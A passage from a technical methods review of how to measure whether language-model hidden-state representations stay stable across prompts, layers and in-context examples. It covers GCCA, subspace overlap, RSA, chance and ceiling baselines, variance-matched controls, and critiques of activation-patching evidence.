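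### Fitting on one half and scoring on the other

The researcher splits the descriptions at random into 1,000 fitting items and 1,000 held-out items, using the same split for every prompt. Near-duplicates belong on the same side. *Beyond Accuracy*, for example, kept all the translations of a maths problem together. The researcher also chooses the layer using only the fitting items, then proceeds as follows:

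1. For each prompt, compute the mean and the top 50 principal components of the fitting items.
2. Run GCCA on the component scores to get each prompt's weights.
3. Apply the same means, components and weights to the held-out items.
4. Correlate the resulting readings between prompts.

The test should fit GCCA to prompts 1, 4, 5 and 6 only. If it used all six, a pattern that the three paraphrases share perfectly and the questions lack would have an eigenvalue of 3. That pattern would rank above one that all six prompts share with pairwise correlations of 0.39, which has an eigenvalue of 2.95. The weights for prompts 2 and 3 can be calculated afterwards by regressing the consensus patterns on each prompt's component scores.

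Scores on the fitting items are too high because the weights are fitted partly to chance agreement in those items. With 50 components and 1,000 items, two unrelated prompts have a mean squared canonical correlation of 50/999, or 0.05, and a largest canonical correlation of about 0.44. For normally distributed data, a single true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.45, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.44 expected by chance. On the held-out items the weights are fixed, so the readings of unrelated prompts correlate at 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

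Canonical correlations can fall sharply on data that were not used for fitting. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* re-examined a link between brain connectivity and symptoms. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97 on the fitting sample, but 0.07 and −0.07 under cross-validation.

*On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which cross-validated correlations, computed on held-out data, were too low by about as much as correlations computed on the data used for fitting were too high. Reporting both therefore gives a rough range for the true value.

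Estimating the weights accurately takes more data. For a true correlation of 0.3, Helmer and colleagues estimate that CCA needs about 50 samples per feature, counting the features on both sides, to keep errors in the correlation and the weights below 10%. Two prompts with 50 components each have 100 features, so the 1,000 fitting items provide only 10 samples per feature. Keeping ten components per prompt would raise this to 50 but lose any shared pattern outside those ten. Strong correlations need fewer items, so this design is better suited to finding strong shared patterns than to interpreting the weights of weak ones.

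RSA on the full hidden states fits no weights, so the researcher can run it on all 2,000 items. If the researcher instead computes distances inside a fitted GCCA subspace, as Xu and colleagues do, the held-out items are the right ones to use.

### Finding the ceiling

Subspace overlap allows a direct split-half comparison because it doesn't need paired items. The researcher fits 50 components to prompt 1 on each half of the items and measures the overlap between the two subspaces. To compare prompts 1 and 4, the researcher measures the overlap between prompt 1's subspace from one half and prompt 4's from the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Every comparison then uses subspaces fitted to different sets of 1,000 items.

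Suppose that prompt 1 overlaps with itself by 0.60 and prompt 4 with itself by 0.45. The expected overlap between them can't exceed the geometric mean of these values:

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{0.60 \times 0.45} = 0.52$$

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because overlap is a normalised dot product between projectors and the two halves have independent errors. Identical subspaces estimated this imprecisely would have an overlap of only about 0.52, so an observed overlap of 0.35 does not mean that the prompts share only a third of their directions.

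This check can also show that estimation error doesn't fully explain a low overlap. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) compared the directions that control an AI agent's safety judgements with those that control its actions. In a Mistral model, the overlap at rank 16 fell from 3.16% at layer 8 to below 1% at layers 24 to 32. Subspaces of the same kind, fitted to different halves of the scenarios, agreed much more closely.

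This split doesn't work for canonical correlation or RSA, because the two halves contain different items and have no matching rows. Rerunning the same text gives the same hidden states and a score of 1, so it can't serve as a baseline either. Paraphrased prompts can. If RSA is 0.70 between prompts 1 and 2, which are paraphrases, and 0.68 between prompts 1 and 4, which set different tasks, the new task has changed the geometry barely more than rewording did. If the paraphrases score 0.95 instead, the same 0.68 is evidence of a task effect.

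The similarity between paraphrases isn't a strict ceiling, because rewording a prompt can change the representation. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's results are somewhat reassuring, since the maps they fitted between two prompts' hidden states were largely stable when they reworded the target prompt. This design also has paraphrases only for the naming task, so it can't show whether the edibility question is unusually sensitive to wording. A better version would include two wordings of every question.

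When each item's hidden state is an average over several sentences, the researcher can split the sentences instead and compute a split-half ceiling for RSA. Each half has only half the data, so the correlation between halves underestimates the reliability of the full data. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects a split-half correlation r to 2r/(1 + r). *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used it to estimate how reproducible the effects of irrelevant context are on a model's answers to particular questions. On one benchmark, the lowest split-half correlation was 0.60, which the formula corrects to 0.75. The formula applies to correlations, not to subspace overlap.

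Using the same sentences in both contexts can inflate agreement. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared two language models and found that the correlation between their matrices was 0.035 higher (standard error 0.016) with shared sentences than with different ones.

### Reading a score between chance and the ceiling

A simple rescaling places chance at 0 and the ceiling at 1:

$$\text{position} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{chance}}$$

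For overlap between 50-dimensional subspaces, chance is 50/4,096, or 0.012. The observed overlap of 0.35 is about two thirds of the way from chance to the ceiling of 0.52, since (0.35 − 0.012)/(0.52 − 0.012) = 0.67. On this scale the agreement is fairly strong, although the raw value looked weak.

The raw score should always appear beside the rescaled one. If the ceiling were 0.03, an overlap of 0.025 would rescale to 0.72, but a change of 0.005 in either number would change that score greatly. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, which divides by the ceiling without subtracting chance, gives the same warning. It also treats corrected values above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed.

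### Random subspaces matched for variance

The chance value of 0.012 is a weak control for overlap. In this design, the stricter control based on the data's own covariance takes four steps:

1. Pool the centred hidden states from all six prompts and compute their covariance matrix.
2. Draw 50 random vectors with that covariance and convert them into an orthonormal basis.
3. Draw a second basis in the same way and measure the overlap.
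4. Repeat 1,000 times to get a distribution.

Suppose these random subspaces overlap by 0.25 on average, as they would if the variance were spread evenly over 200 directions. The observed 0.35 is only 1.4 times this new chance value, compared with 29 times the first one, and its position drops from 0.67 to 0.37. Most of the overlap could come from directions that are prominent under any of these prompts. This control is conservative because the pooled covariance includes whatever prompts 1 and 4 share. Estimating the covariance from unrelated text instead would show whether the agreement exceeds what the model's usual directions produce.

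The control can also make a low score more informative. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* found near-zero alignment between the directions active while monkeys prepared a reach and those active while they moved. Random directions among 98 or 127 recorded neurons would also align weakly, but the observed alignment was significantly below that of variance-matched subspaces, so the two phases were more separate than expected by chance. A linear readout of the preparatory activity still predicted the movement activity with an R² of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other, so the separation didn't mean the information was lost.

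The researcher must also draw the random subspaces from the space where the measured subspaces were fitted. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted ten-dimensional subspaces after reducing hidden states to 200 principal components, so the chance overlap is 10/200 = 0.05, about twenty times the value for 4,096 dimensions.

RSA and CKA inside a subspace also need a random-subspace control, because a random projection roughly preserves the distances between items. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* projected the same activations onto probe directions and onto random directions, and got CKA values of up to about 0.2 with the random directions. If RSA between prompts is 0.8 in the GCCA subspace and 0.78 in a random subspace of the same size, the geometry is stable, but that stability isn't specific to the GCCA subspace.

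The best control is sometimes another real attribute that could explain the result. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, writing-style subspaces overlapped across domains even more than persona subspaces did, so "persona" might have been just style. To test this, the paper measured the overlap between the shared persona and style subspaces and found a value of 0.18, below the 0.30 threshold set in advance for counting them as distinct. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because almost any intermediate overlap can otherwise be interpreted as either "shared" or "separate".

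### Varying the number of components

Fifty components is an arbitrary choice, so the researcher repeats the analysis with other values of k. The chance values change each time:

| k | Mean squared canonical correlation, 1,000 items | Largest canonical correlation, 1,000 items | Overlap, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.024 |
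| 200 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.049 |

Raw canonical correlations at different k are therefore not comparable, as *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018) also warns. The ceiling needs recalculating for each k too, because weaker components are usually harder to estimate.

Sweeping k, the number of directions compared, can reverse a conclusion drawn from a single value. If two prompts share their ten strongest directions and no others, the overlap is 1 at k = 10 but only 0.2 at k = 50. Testing only k = 10 would suggest that the prompts use the same subspace, while testing only k = 50 would suggest that their subspaces are mostly different. The full curve shows that the prompts share the strongest directions and differ in the weaker ones.

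The main analysis should still use one value of k, chosen before the prompts are compared. *Hybrid dedicated and distributed coding in PMd/M1 provides separation and interaction*, a study of arm movements, estimated that about three to five components minimised cross-validated reconstruction error, and used four. With this method, the activations being predicted must be left out when computing the projection, because otherwise every added component lowers the error. Helmer and colleagues advise against a fixed default such as 100. In their largest dataset, the canonical correlation levelled off after 20 to 40 brain-imaging components.

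### Reporting the mean shift

Because centring hides the mean shift between two prompts, the researcher should report it separately, by comparing its squared length with the average squared distance that an item moves:

$$\text{shift share} = \frac{\lVert \mu_4 - \mu_1 \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i^{(4)} - x_i^{(1)} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_4$ are the mean hidden states under prompts 1 and 4, and $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(4)}$ are item i's hidden states. If the numerator is 60 and the denominator is 100, then GCCA, overlap and RSA do not detect 60% of the change.

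A share this large is plausible. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted increasingly flexible maps from one prompt's hidden states to another's, and the mean shift explained more of the change on held-out items than any later refinement. Adding only this shift also moved the model's answers substantially towards those it gave for the second prompt. A study could therefore find near-perfect stability on all three measures even though the model's behaviour has changed.

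### What a paper should report

- The prompts, layer and token position, and how the researchers chose the layer.
- The number of items, how they were split, and which items stayed together.
- The number of components, the share of variance they keep, any ridge term, and the distance and correlation used for RSA.
- Scores on both the fitting items and the held-out items.
- The chance value for each score, including a variance-matched control for overlap.
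- The split-half or paraphrase score, beside the raw score between contexts.
- Results for several values of k, with chance and ceiling recalculated for each.
- The size of the mean shift.
- The score for every pair of contexts, since an average over 15 pairs can hide one prompt that differs from all the others.

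## Evidence across layers and sets of in-context examples

Xu and colleagues measured stability with GCCA, subspace overlap and RSA, then tested whether the model uses the subspace they found. These causal tests are the stronger part of the study, because every model has more activations than there are items, and some of the geometric scores would therefore be close to perfect whatever the model represented.

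### The reverse-dictionary task

Each prompt starts with demonstrations, such as "dried grape ⇒ raisin", and ends with a new description for the model to name. The items come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday object concepts. Xu and colleagues drew demonstrations from a random 20% of the concepts and tested on the remaining 1,483 or so. They used 1 to 48 demonstrations per prompt and ran each condition five times, with a different set each time. A context here is either a layer or a set of demonstrations, and the task is always the same.

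The experiments used six base models, with no instruction tuning: Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B), Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B and 32B). Llama-3.1-70B named 74.6% of the concepts correctly after one demonstration and 88.0% after 24, with little improvement beyond that.

To choose layers for GCCA, the researchers kept enough principal components at each layer to explain 95% of the variance and measured the overlap between every pair of layers. In Llama-3.1-70B, overlap was low until about layers 36 to 40 and stayed high afterwards. The number of components needed also rose sharply at that depth. They then fitted GCCA to layers 38 to 79 together. Within the resulting subspace, the layers' readings had correlations and RSA scores close to 1, but the overlap between their weight matrices fell gradually as the layers got further apart.

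To compare demonstration sets, they fitted GCCA separately for each set. RSA scores and subspace overlap between sets rose as the number of demonstrations went from 1 to 24, then levelled off. Agreement was highest in the larger models. The other models showed the same general pattern, although the shared subspace appeared relatively later in the Qwen models. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results on antonyms, capitals, landmarks and national parks.

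According to the abstract, the representational structure "persists across contexts". *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, the ICML 2026 version, instead describes alignment that increases with more demonstrations, which is closer to the evidence.

### How the residual stream makes layers overlap

Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever an earlier layer added stays there until a later layer cancels it. This alone can make the representations at two layers overlap.

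Suppose the hidden states at layer 40 vary equally along ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Each of the next 30 layers adds an unrelated update with a total variance of 1, spread evenly over 1,000 other directions. By layer 70, the updates account for three quarters of the variance, but each of their directions has a variance of only 0.03. The top ten components are still the original ten, so the overlap at k = 10 is 1. Reaching the 95% variance threshold at layer 70 takes about 940 components, and the overlap is still 1 because the larger subspace contains the smaller one.

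High overlap between late layers therefore shows that these layers don't overwrite the earlier directions, but not that they read those directions. The residual stream doesn't guarantee high overlap, since the early layers of the same model overlap little.

Chance can't explain the result in Llama-3.1-70B. With 1,483 items, a layer has at most 1,482 components, and each layer has 8,192 activations, so random overlap is at most 1,482/8,192, or 0.18. Qwen2.5-3B has only 2,048 activations per layer, so the limit is 0.72, and a high overlap would be much weaker evidence of stability.

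What each layer adds is more informative than the running sums. Xu and colleagues measured this for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They projected each head's output into the shared subspace, then measured the projection's size and its alignment with the hidden states there. In the early and middle layers, the heads that mattered most for the task made larger and better-aligned contributions to the subspace than other heads did. In later layers, their contributions shrank but stayed aligned.

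This is some evidence that later layers reinforce the existing pattern. But the hidden state already includes the head's own output, so some alignment is expected anyway. If a head's output made up 1% of the hidden state's squared length and was orthogonal to the rest, its cosine similarity with the hidden state would still be 0.1.

### GCCA with more activations than items

The models have 2,048 to 8,192 activations, and there are about 1,483 items, so without regularisation every layer would fit every consensus pattern perfectly.

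Xu and colleagues used a ridge term of 0.01, which they describe as a choice for numerical stability. With a ridge this small, a component loses more than 10% only if its squared singular value is below 0.09, which for 1,483 items means a standard deviation below 0.008. Unless many components are that weak, the ridge changes almost nothing, and the readings from layer ℓ are

$$Y_\ell = X_\ell W_\ell \approx G$$

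for every layer. G is the same matrix each time, so the readings correlate at nearly 1 across layers, and so do their distance matrices. If we replaced the hidden states at layer 60 with random noise of similar size and refitted, both scores would still be close to 1. The near-perfect alignment and RSA across layers are therefore almost built into the method.

Truncating each layer before GCCA could avoid this, but it is unclear whether the researchers did so. The paper's appendix defines GCCA on the full hidden states and gives no truncation step. The limitations section describes the method as "SVD followed by GCCA", but this could refer to the SVD used to choose the layers.

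Truncation would make little difference at the reported rank. GCCA found a 1,180-dimensional subspace in Llama-3.1-70B, and the weights can span 1,180 dimensions in every layer only if each layer keeps at least 1,180 components. With that many components, a random pattern over the items would already have an average R² of 0.80. Applying the fitted weights to new concepts would be a much better test of whether the layers share linear structure.

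The permutation test doesn't solve the problem. Shuffling the items leaves the sum of the GCCA eigenvalues unchanged, so the real eigenvalues can't all be above the shuffled ones. Suppose three patterns have squared singular values of 100, 10 and 1 in every layer. The ridge multiplies them by 0.9999, 0.999 and 0.990. If we shuffle many layers independently, the patterns mix and all three values move towards their average, 0.996. The first two real eigenvalues exceed the shuffled ones by less than half a percent and the third does not exceed them, so the test gives a rank of 2.

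With a negligible ridge, the rank roughly counts the patterns that shrink less than average. A few very weak patterns pull the average down, so most of the others are counted. This would explain why the rank is 1,180, or 80% of the 1,482 available dimensions. The test detects a real correspondence between layers, but mainly in which patterns are weak, and the residual stream alone would produce that.

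### Ranks larger than the number of items

The reported rank for Qwen2.5-3B is 1,537, but 1,483 centred items can have a rank of at most 1,482. GCCA may have also included some concepts from the demonstration pool. The saturation would remain even then, because the full set has 1,854 concepts, fewer than the smallest model's 2,048 activations.

The full set is also too small for the largest rank in the paper's robustness check, which tested ranks of 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 in Llama-3.1-70B. RSA between layers stayed close to 1 up to rank 1,024, then fell markedly at 2,048. The researchers suggest that the larger subspace includes directions that are less consistently shared.

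A simpler explanation is that 2,048 orthonormal patterns over 1,854 items can't exist. Once G contains every possible centred pattern, all pairs of items have the same dot product, −1/n, and the same cosine distance. RSA then has no structure to compare, so the result depends on the slight shrinkage from the ridge, rounding errors, and whatever the software puts in the surplus columns.

### Comparing sets of demonstrations

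The comparison between demonstration sets is more informative because each set has its own G, and two separately fitted matrices need not agree. RSA also has a chance level of zero, so the rising scores reflect real similarity.

At the selected rank, however, it is an odd similarity. The columns of G all have length 1, so RSA gives the strong and weak patterns equal weight. If $g_i$ holds item i's coordinates on the patterns that GCCA keeps, and $h_i$ holds its coordinates on the patterns that GCCA drops, then for two different items

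$$g_i^\top g_j = -\frac{1}{n} - h_i^\top h_j$$

Two items therefore look similar in the subspace when they are dissimilar in the omitted patterns. The four-word example has three possible patterns. If we keep the first two with equal weight, raisin is at (½, ½) and moon is at (−½, −½). They are as far apart as possible because the omitted third pattern gives them the same value.

If 1,180 of 1,482 patterns remain, the 302 left out, mostly the weakest, determine which items look alike. The cosine similarities between items would typically be only about 0.013 in size, so RSA at this rank is a poor measure of whether concepts keep their main relations to one another. The results at rank 64 are better evidence because most patterns are left out and those that remain are strong in every layer. Agreement between sets of 24 demonstrations was also relatively high at rank 64.

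Xu and colleagues interpret the rise with more demonstrations as a sign that the model builds a more abstract structure as evidence accumulates. The rise could also have other causes. A single demonstration may leave the task unclear, while prompts with 24 demonstrations are more alike in how well they specify it. The variation in accuracy across runs also fell, from 4.69 percentage points with one demonstration to 0.32 with 24. Presenting the same 24 demonstrations in a different order would give a useful reference score, as would testing an untrained copy of the model.

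### Random overlap and model size

The chance level for overlap between demonstration sets is the rank r divided by d, so it differs between models:

| Model | Activations | Layers in GCCA | Median rank | Random overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 42 | 1,180 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 14 | 1,221 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 16 | 1,250 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 16 | 1,245 | 0.30 |
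| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 7 | 1,292 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 5 | 1,537 | 0.75 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, two subspaces of this size must share at least 1,026 dimensions, so their overlap can't be lower than 0.67.

The chance baseline is about 0.6 higher for the smallest model than for the largest, yet the largest still had higher agreement between contexts. Correcting for chance would widen that gap, so the baseline does not explain the reported advantage of large models in overlap.

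The paper also argues that large models encode the shared structure more compactly, because their ranks are lower. This is less convincing because the ranks are not directly comparable. The number of layers in GCCA ranges from 5 to 42, which changes the eigenvalues that the permutation test compares.

### The causal tests in Llama-3.1-70B

Activation patching copies part of a hidden state from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Xu and colleagues first corrupted the prompt, which made the correct word less likely. They then replaced the part of the hidden state inside the GCCA subspace with the corresponding part from the clean run:

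$$h^{\text{patch}} = h^{\text{corr}} + P\,(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corr}})$$

where P projects onto the subspace. Recovery is the share of the lost log-probability that the patch restores. For example, if corruption lowers the probability of "raisin" from 0.8 to 0.01, a recovery of 90% brings it back to 0.52.

| Corrupted part of the prompt | Peak recovery | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the demonstrations | 90.9% | about 40 |
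| Words in the demonstrations | 87.8% | about 40 |
| Description to be named | 98.2% | about 42 |

Random subspaces of the same rank recovered much less. When the final description was corrupted, the patch still recovered 82.2% at layer 78. Recovery from corrupted demonstrations declined earlier and dropped sharply at layer 79.

The paper attributes the earlier decline to later computations that depend on the corrupted context. But patching at a later layer leaves fewer layers that the corrupted demonstrations can affect, and replacing the whole hidden state at the last layer would restore the clean output exactly. The decline more likely means that more of the relevant information lies outside the subspace in late layers. This is consistent with the paper's explanation of the final drop, which is that the model switches from concepts to the surface form of the word.

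Ablation, which sets the part of the hidden state inside the subspace to zero, lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 around layers 44–45 and 77–78. A drop of 1 would reduce a probability of 0.8 to 0.29. This effect is substantial, but it would take a drop of about 7 to reduce the model to a uniform guess among 1,483 words.

The model may partly recover because later attention layers can retrieve the description again from earlier tokens. Ablation also did less damage with more demonstrations. If anything, this is evidence that the model relies on the subspace less, although the researchers interpret it as more robust reliance.

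Isolation does the reverse, keeping only the part of the hidden state inside the subspace. Performance stayed close to normal in most layers, even though isolation deletes everything along the other 7,012 dimensions. This includes any part of the mean hidden state outside the subspace, which was absent from GCCA's input because of centring. The result is therefore good evidence that the subspace contains most of what later layers need from this token.

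The last experiment is the most relevant to stability. Suppose the model reads the description of a ukulele after one set of demonstrations. The researchers take the difference between the hidden states for raisin and ukulele under a different set of demonstrations, rotate it using a map fitted on other concepts, and add it to the current hidden state. If the relation between the concepts carries over, the model should answer "raisin".

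The effect was large for concepts that were not used to fit the map. At layer 44, the log-odds between the two words moved by 17.1, which multiplies the odds by about 27 million. The transferred difference worked almost as well as one taken from the same context. This is much stronger evidence of stability than RSA between layers, because the transfer could easily have failed.

However, this result doesn't fully establish that the model reasons with a structure of related concepts. All the prompts ask for the same word, and the matrix that converts the final hidden state into word probabilities never changes. By the late layers, the hidden state for raisin must therefore contain something that makes "raisin" likely, whatever the demonstrations were. The transfer may carry over this information rather than a relation between concepts. Asking different questions about the same objects would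 help distinguish these possibilities.

### What the random control leaves open

The random subspaces have the same dimension as the GCCA subspace but don't contain the same amount of the hidden state. On average, a random patch moves a linear readout r/d of the way from the corrupted value to the clean one, where r is the dimension of the subspace and d is the dimension of the hidden state. This fraction is 14% in Llama-3.1-70B, which makes the random patch a weak baseline, and 75% in Qwen2.5-3B, where the random patch restores most of the clean hidden state.

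Random subspaces often matched or beat the GCCA subspace in Qwen2.5-3B. Xu and colleagues conclude that small models use more diffuse representations. That may be true, but one would also expect this result from a random control that covers three quarters of the space. Across the six models, the control gets stronger as the models get smaller, so the effects of model size and control strength can't be separated. The unequal baselines favour the large models, and using the same small value of r/d in every model would make the comparison fairer.

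Even in the largest model, the GCCA subspace's advantage over a random subspace mostly shows that it contains directions along which the items vary. A control matched for variance would test whether GCCA found anything more specific. The simplest such control uses the same number of top principal components from the same layer.

At rank 1,180, such a control could not differ much from the GCCA subspace. The GCCA weights lie within the about 1,482 dimensions that the items span, and a random 1,180-dimensional subspace of that span would overlap with them by 0.80 on average. The control would be more informative at rank 64. The GCCA subspace beat random subspaces at that rank too, but random subspaces of that size contain only 0.8% of the squared length of a typical vector. The ridge also favours patterns with high variance in every layer, so the top 64 principal components might do just as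 well.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) shows how much this control can matter. The experiment swapped eight-dimensional parts of hidden states between an original model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of the score gap between the two models that each swap closed.

| Direction of the patch | Fitted subspace | Top principal components | Random subspace |
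|---|---|---|---|
| Original model into trained model | 75% | 22% | −3% |
| Trained model into original model | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The fitted subspace had a larger effect than both controls, so the paper's claim still holds. But in the second row, ordinary principal components produced half of the fitted subspace's effect, whereas the random control produced only a fifth.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* acknowledges that its random control removes a much smaller share of the hidden state than its persona subspace does. Its result therefore can't separate the effect of removing that subspace from the effect of removing any directions the model uses heavily. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) rescales the random component to the same length as the learned one. This matches the size of the change, but a large change in a random direction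 may create a hidden state that no real prompt would produce.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the causal tests show that changing the GCCA subspace changes the answer, and that the subspace holds most of the information needed to give it. Without a variance-matched control, they don't show that this subspace is special among high-variance directions.

### When subspace patching misleads

Patching can also succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network that copies its input, x. The network computes three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first activation has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries x to the output.

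Suppose the current input is 1 and we patch from a run with input 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third activation, which normally determines the output. Instead, the patch uses the difference between the two inputs' first activations to change the second activation, which is normally 0.

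The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John are together and John gives something to someone, so the correct completion is "Mary". Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

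| Location | Trained direction | After removing the part with no downstream effect | Whole component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer didn't help. The effect also appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces, and even after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones. The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. The researchers recommend patching the residual stream because nothing computed earlier at that token can bypass it.

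Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the test in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In the tiny network, even the third activation, which is the obvious correct direction, fails it. When the part with no downstream effect is removed, patching that direction from input 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They see such cases as facts about distributed representations, not illusions. They also note that the feed-forward patch flipped at most 4.2% of GPT-2's answers.

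The objection to the test is correct, and the original paper says that the labels in its tiny network depend on the choice of axes. The GPT-2 case is harder to dismiss because the whole-layer patch and the random weights are separate evidence that the layer wasn't carrying the signal.

Later work addressed the general problem of unnatural hidden states rather than individual examples. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a model whose states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found that several common intervention methods produce unnatural states. These states are harmless for many purposes if they have no effect on later layers, but not if they activate a hidden pathway.

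Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to see which interventions would use them. When the pathways were visible in individual units, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on a pronoun task depended mostly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied on such activity when DAS had to avoid the main directions at the final token.

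The study by Xu and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because they patched the residual stream and because GCCA chooses its subspace by agreement between layers, without using the model's output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own patching on similar grounds, but adds that its subspaces are nearly independent, so their contents can safely be recombined. GCCA does not ensure this independence, so a component from the clean run may not be compatible with the rest of the corrupted activation.

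In the planted-pathway experiments, a patched state's distance from its nearest natural neighbour did worse than chance at identifying false successes on the pronoun task, so this distance is not a reliable warning. Liu and Chen instead restrict later units to the range they show in natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the effect disappears. This worked well for pathways visible in individual units, but not reliably for those that only produced unusual combinations of unit activity. Applying the same check to the Llama-3.1-70B patches would show whether the 90.9% and 98.2% recoveries depend on unusual activity in individual units.

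## Evidence across prompts and conversations

When only the instruction changes, most of the change in the hidden states is a shift that is the same for every item. Centring removes that shift, so GCCA, subspace overlap and RSA do not detect the largest effect of a new prompt. A long conversation can instead reverse a direction for some items but not others. The three measures can also fail to detect this reversal, depending on which items the researcher tests.

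### Five maps from one prompt to another

Cheng and Kriegeskorte recorded models' hidden states for the same items under two prompts and asked how complex a map must be to turn one set of states into the other. They used three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) with three text datasets, and three vision-language models with three image datasets. Each dataset has 1,000 to 1,920 items and two attributes that a prompt can ask about. One dataset contains 1,920 short stories that combine eight emotions with eight topics. The hidden states come from the last token of the prompt.

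They fitted five maps, each of which includes the one before it as a special case:

| Map | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Translation | Add one vector to every item |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | Also turn or reflect the whole set and multiply it by one number |
| Axis scaling | Also multiply each activation by its own number after the rotation |
| Affine | Apply any linear map and add a vector |
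| Nonlinear | Pass each item through a small neural network |

They fitted each map f on four fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, using the share of the squared change that it explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i^B - f(x_i^A) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i^B - x_i^A \rVert^2}$$

For a translation, this is the shift share from the previous design, calculated on held-out items. Each later map's contribution is only the increase in R² it produces.

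Translation explained the largest share of the change in hidden states, affine maps added the second-largest and rotation the third-largest. Axis scaling and the nonlinear map added little. Translation dominated in the early layers, where the prompts changed the hidden states by at most about 1% of their squared length. In the top layers the change grew to between 10% and 100%, and the other maps contributed more. Translation explained less of the change in the early layers of OPT-2.7B, the only one of the three language models without instruction tuning.

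The affine share is probably an underestimate. In Llama-3-8B, an affine map has about 17 million weights, and even the largest text dataset has only 1,536 training items, so estimation error lowers the held-out score.

### A small share of the change can carry the geometry

The maps rank differently when they are judged by how well they recover the geometry. Cheng and Kriegeskorte built a target RDM from the labels that the second prompt asks about, such as the number of people in each image, and correlated it with the RDM of the mapped hidden states. Translation and rotation with uniform scaling can't affect this correlation, because they preserve the order of the distances. Axis scaling raised it a little. The affine map brought it close to the correlation for the second prompt's own hidden states, and the nonlinear map raised it slightly further.

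The four words used to compare the measures' invariances show how this can happen. Their hidden states under prompt A, ignoring the two empty activations, are (2, 1) for raisin, (2, −1) for crepe, (−2, 1) for ukulele and (−2, −1) for moon. Suppose prompt B adds 10 to the first activation and quadruples the second, so raisin moves to (12, 4).

| Map | Share of the change it adds | RSA with prompt B after mapping |
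|---|---|---|
| Translation | 91.7% | 0.5 |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | 1.7% | 0.5 |
| Axis scaling | 6.6% | 1 |

Centring removes the 91.7%, so only the fourfold stretch from the earlier comparison remains. That stretch lowers RSA but leaves canonical correlation and subspace overlap at 1.

Canonical correlation is unaffected by an affine change only if the change is invertible. Cheng and Kriegeskorte didn't fit the reverse maps that would show whether any information was lost under prompt B.

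They interpret the affine map's advantage as a sign that prompts mix features across dimensions, but it could also have a simpler cause. The axis-scaling map multiplies each activation separately, so it can reproduce a stretch along one activation but not an equally simple stretch along a diagonal between two activations. The affine map can reproduce both. Since there is little reason to expect a prompt to stretch hidden states along single activations, some advantage for the affine map is unsurprising.

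### Replacing one hidden state

To test whether the maps matter for behaviour, the researchers ran a model under prompt A, replaced the last prompt token's hidden state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted the real hidden state from prompt B instead. Answers generally improved as the maps became more flexible, and approached the quality of those produced with the real prompt B state.

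Rotation helped even though it leaves RSA unchanged. Example answers from LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, suggest why. The target prompt asked how many people were in an image, and the replacement was at layer 22 of 28.

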